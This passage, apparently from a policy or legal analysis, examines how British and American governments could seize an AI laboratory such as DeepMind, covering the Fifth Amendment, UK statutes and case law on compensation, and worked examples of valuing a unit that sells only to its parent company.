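Any such takeover, even a temporary one, would require compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The government seized coal mines in 1943 to avert a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) it had to pay one company about $2,200 for losses caused by the government's decisions. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), after the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry for several years, the Supreme Court held that the owners could claim for lost customers as well as for the building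 and machines. Under that ruling, a government that took over an AI laboratory and returned it three years later could owe a large sum for users who had moved to competitors.

### What British ministers could do

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 comes close to the German power. When someone acquires control of a company and the government finds a risk to national security, it can impose conditions, reverse the deal or appoint someone to run the business. But the act applies to acquisitions, and Google bought DeepMind before the period it covers. Changes of ownership within a group can count as acquisitions, so ministers might be able to intervene if Alphabet moved DeepMind's single share to another subsidiary.

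The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make regulations to requisition or confiscate property in an emergency. Parliament must approve the regulations within a week, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. That might be enough to secure a data centre in Britain, but not to direct a training run that lasts for months. Ministers could not easily use the Crown's common-law powers instead. In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), which concerned a London hotel the government had requisitioned in the First World War, the House of Lords held that if a statute already regulates what ministers want to do under those powers, they must follow the statute, including its rules on compensation.

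British ministers have a practical advantage because a government with a majority can change the law very fast. Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 on a single Saturday, when it feared that British Steel's Chinese owner would let the blast furnaces go out. The act let ministers direct how the company used its assets while the owner kept the shares. Parliament could pass a similar act for DeepMind, but the act could not move the machines in America or make Kavukcuoglu take instructions from ministers.

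Compensation would also be more flexible. The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' property, but in *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state nationalising an industry may sometimes pay less than full market value. Most of the companies in that case had no share price of their own, so the government had estimated what their shares would have fetched on the stock exchange several years earlier, which the court also allowed. The amount must still be reasonably related to the value of what the state takes, and Alphabet would no doubt ask the American government to press for more.

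A new law in either country could follow Germany's sequence, in which the state first takes temporary control of the voting rights and takes ownership only if that fails. This would give officials time to find out what the unit needs. It would work badly if temporary control frightened suppliers and staff as much as it frightened Gazprom Germania's banks, so the law should specify from the start who will pay the bills and when that control ends.

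### Valuing a unit that sells to its parent

Compensation is usually the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. For a listed company, a valuer can start from the share price before anyone expected the takeover. DeepMind has no share price and almost no outside customers, and Alphabet sets its income.

A valuer who relied on DeepMind Technologies' accounts would get a strangely low figure. The company made a profit of £174 million in 2024, so at 15 times profit it would be worth £2.6 billion. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind, has sought a valuation of up to $50 billion.

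Suppose instead that a whole AI unit costs $10 billion a year to run and charges its parent $11 billion. At the same multiple, its $1 billion profit makes it worth $15 billion. If an outside supplier would charge $14 billion for comparable models, the unit's profit on arm's-length terms would be $4 billion and its value $60 billion. The parent could lose more than that. Without the unit, it would save $10 billion in costs but pay the outside supplier $14 billion, and it might earn $3 billion less because the new models suited its products less well. It would then be $7 billion a year worse off, a loss of $105 billion at that multiple.

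All three figures describe the same unit. American courts generally ask what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained, so the parent would argue for the highest figure. But the courts have often refused to compensate owners for indirect losses to their other businesses. When the government takes part of a single piece of land, courts have been more willing to compensate the owner for damage to the rest. Litigating whether Search and DeepMind form a single property in this sense would be expensive, and all the evidence Google has given that they are integrated would support its claim.

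The licence-back matters here as much as any accounting method. If the parent could keep buying the unit's models for $11 billion a year, it would be only $1 billion a year worse off than when it owned the unit, and $15 billion would be about the right compensation. If the licence were free and covered all future models, the parent would be better off than before, because the state would be paying for its research. The state should therefore negotiate the licence and the compensation together. A valuer would also have to deduct the value of any weights the parent kept.

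The past cases offer less help in setting the amount of compensation, because their approaches would be unfair to the owner of a solvent laboratory. HSBC paid £1 for a bank with net assets of £1.4 billion and soon recorded a gain of about $1.5 billion. The Bank of England justified the treatment of the old owner by comparing it with insolvency. An independent valuer found that holders of the bank's loss-absorbing debt would have received nothing in an insolvency. Germany tied compensation for SEFE to the market value of its shares when the company was close to insolvency.

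Britain used a harsher assumption when it nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008. Parliament told the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its financial support, and the valuer concluded that the shares were worth nothing. An equivalent rule for DeepMind would assume that Google had stopped funding it. The British courts accepted the Northern Rock rule because shareholders had no right to profit from the taxpayer's help. Alphabet would have a much better case against such a rule because DeepMind's funding comes from Google, not the taxpayer.

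The General Aniline settlement avoided the problem by letting the market set the price and dividing the proceeds. A state that intended to hold an AI unit only temporarily could do the same, making an interim payment at the takeover and promising the parent a fixed share of the eventual sale price. The parent would then gain if the unit did well, so it might be less inclined to switch off the machines or hire away the staff. This would help little if the state never meant to sell, or if it had taken over the unit to shut down its best model.
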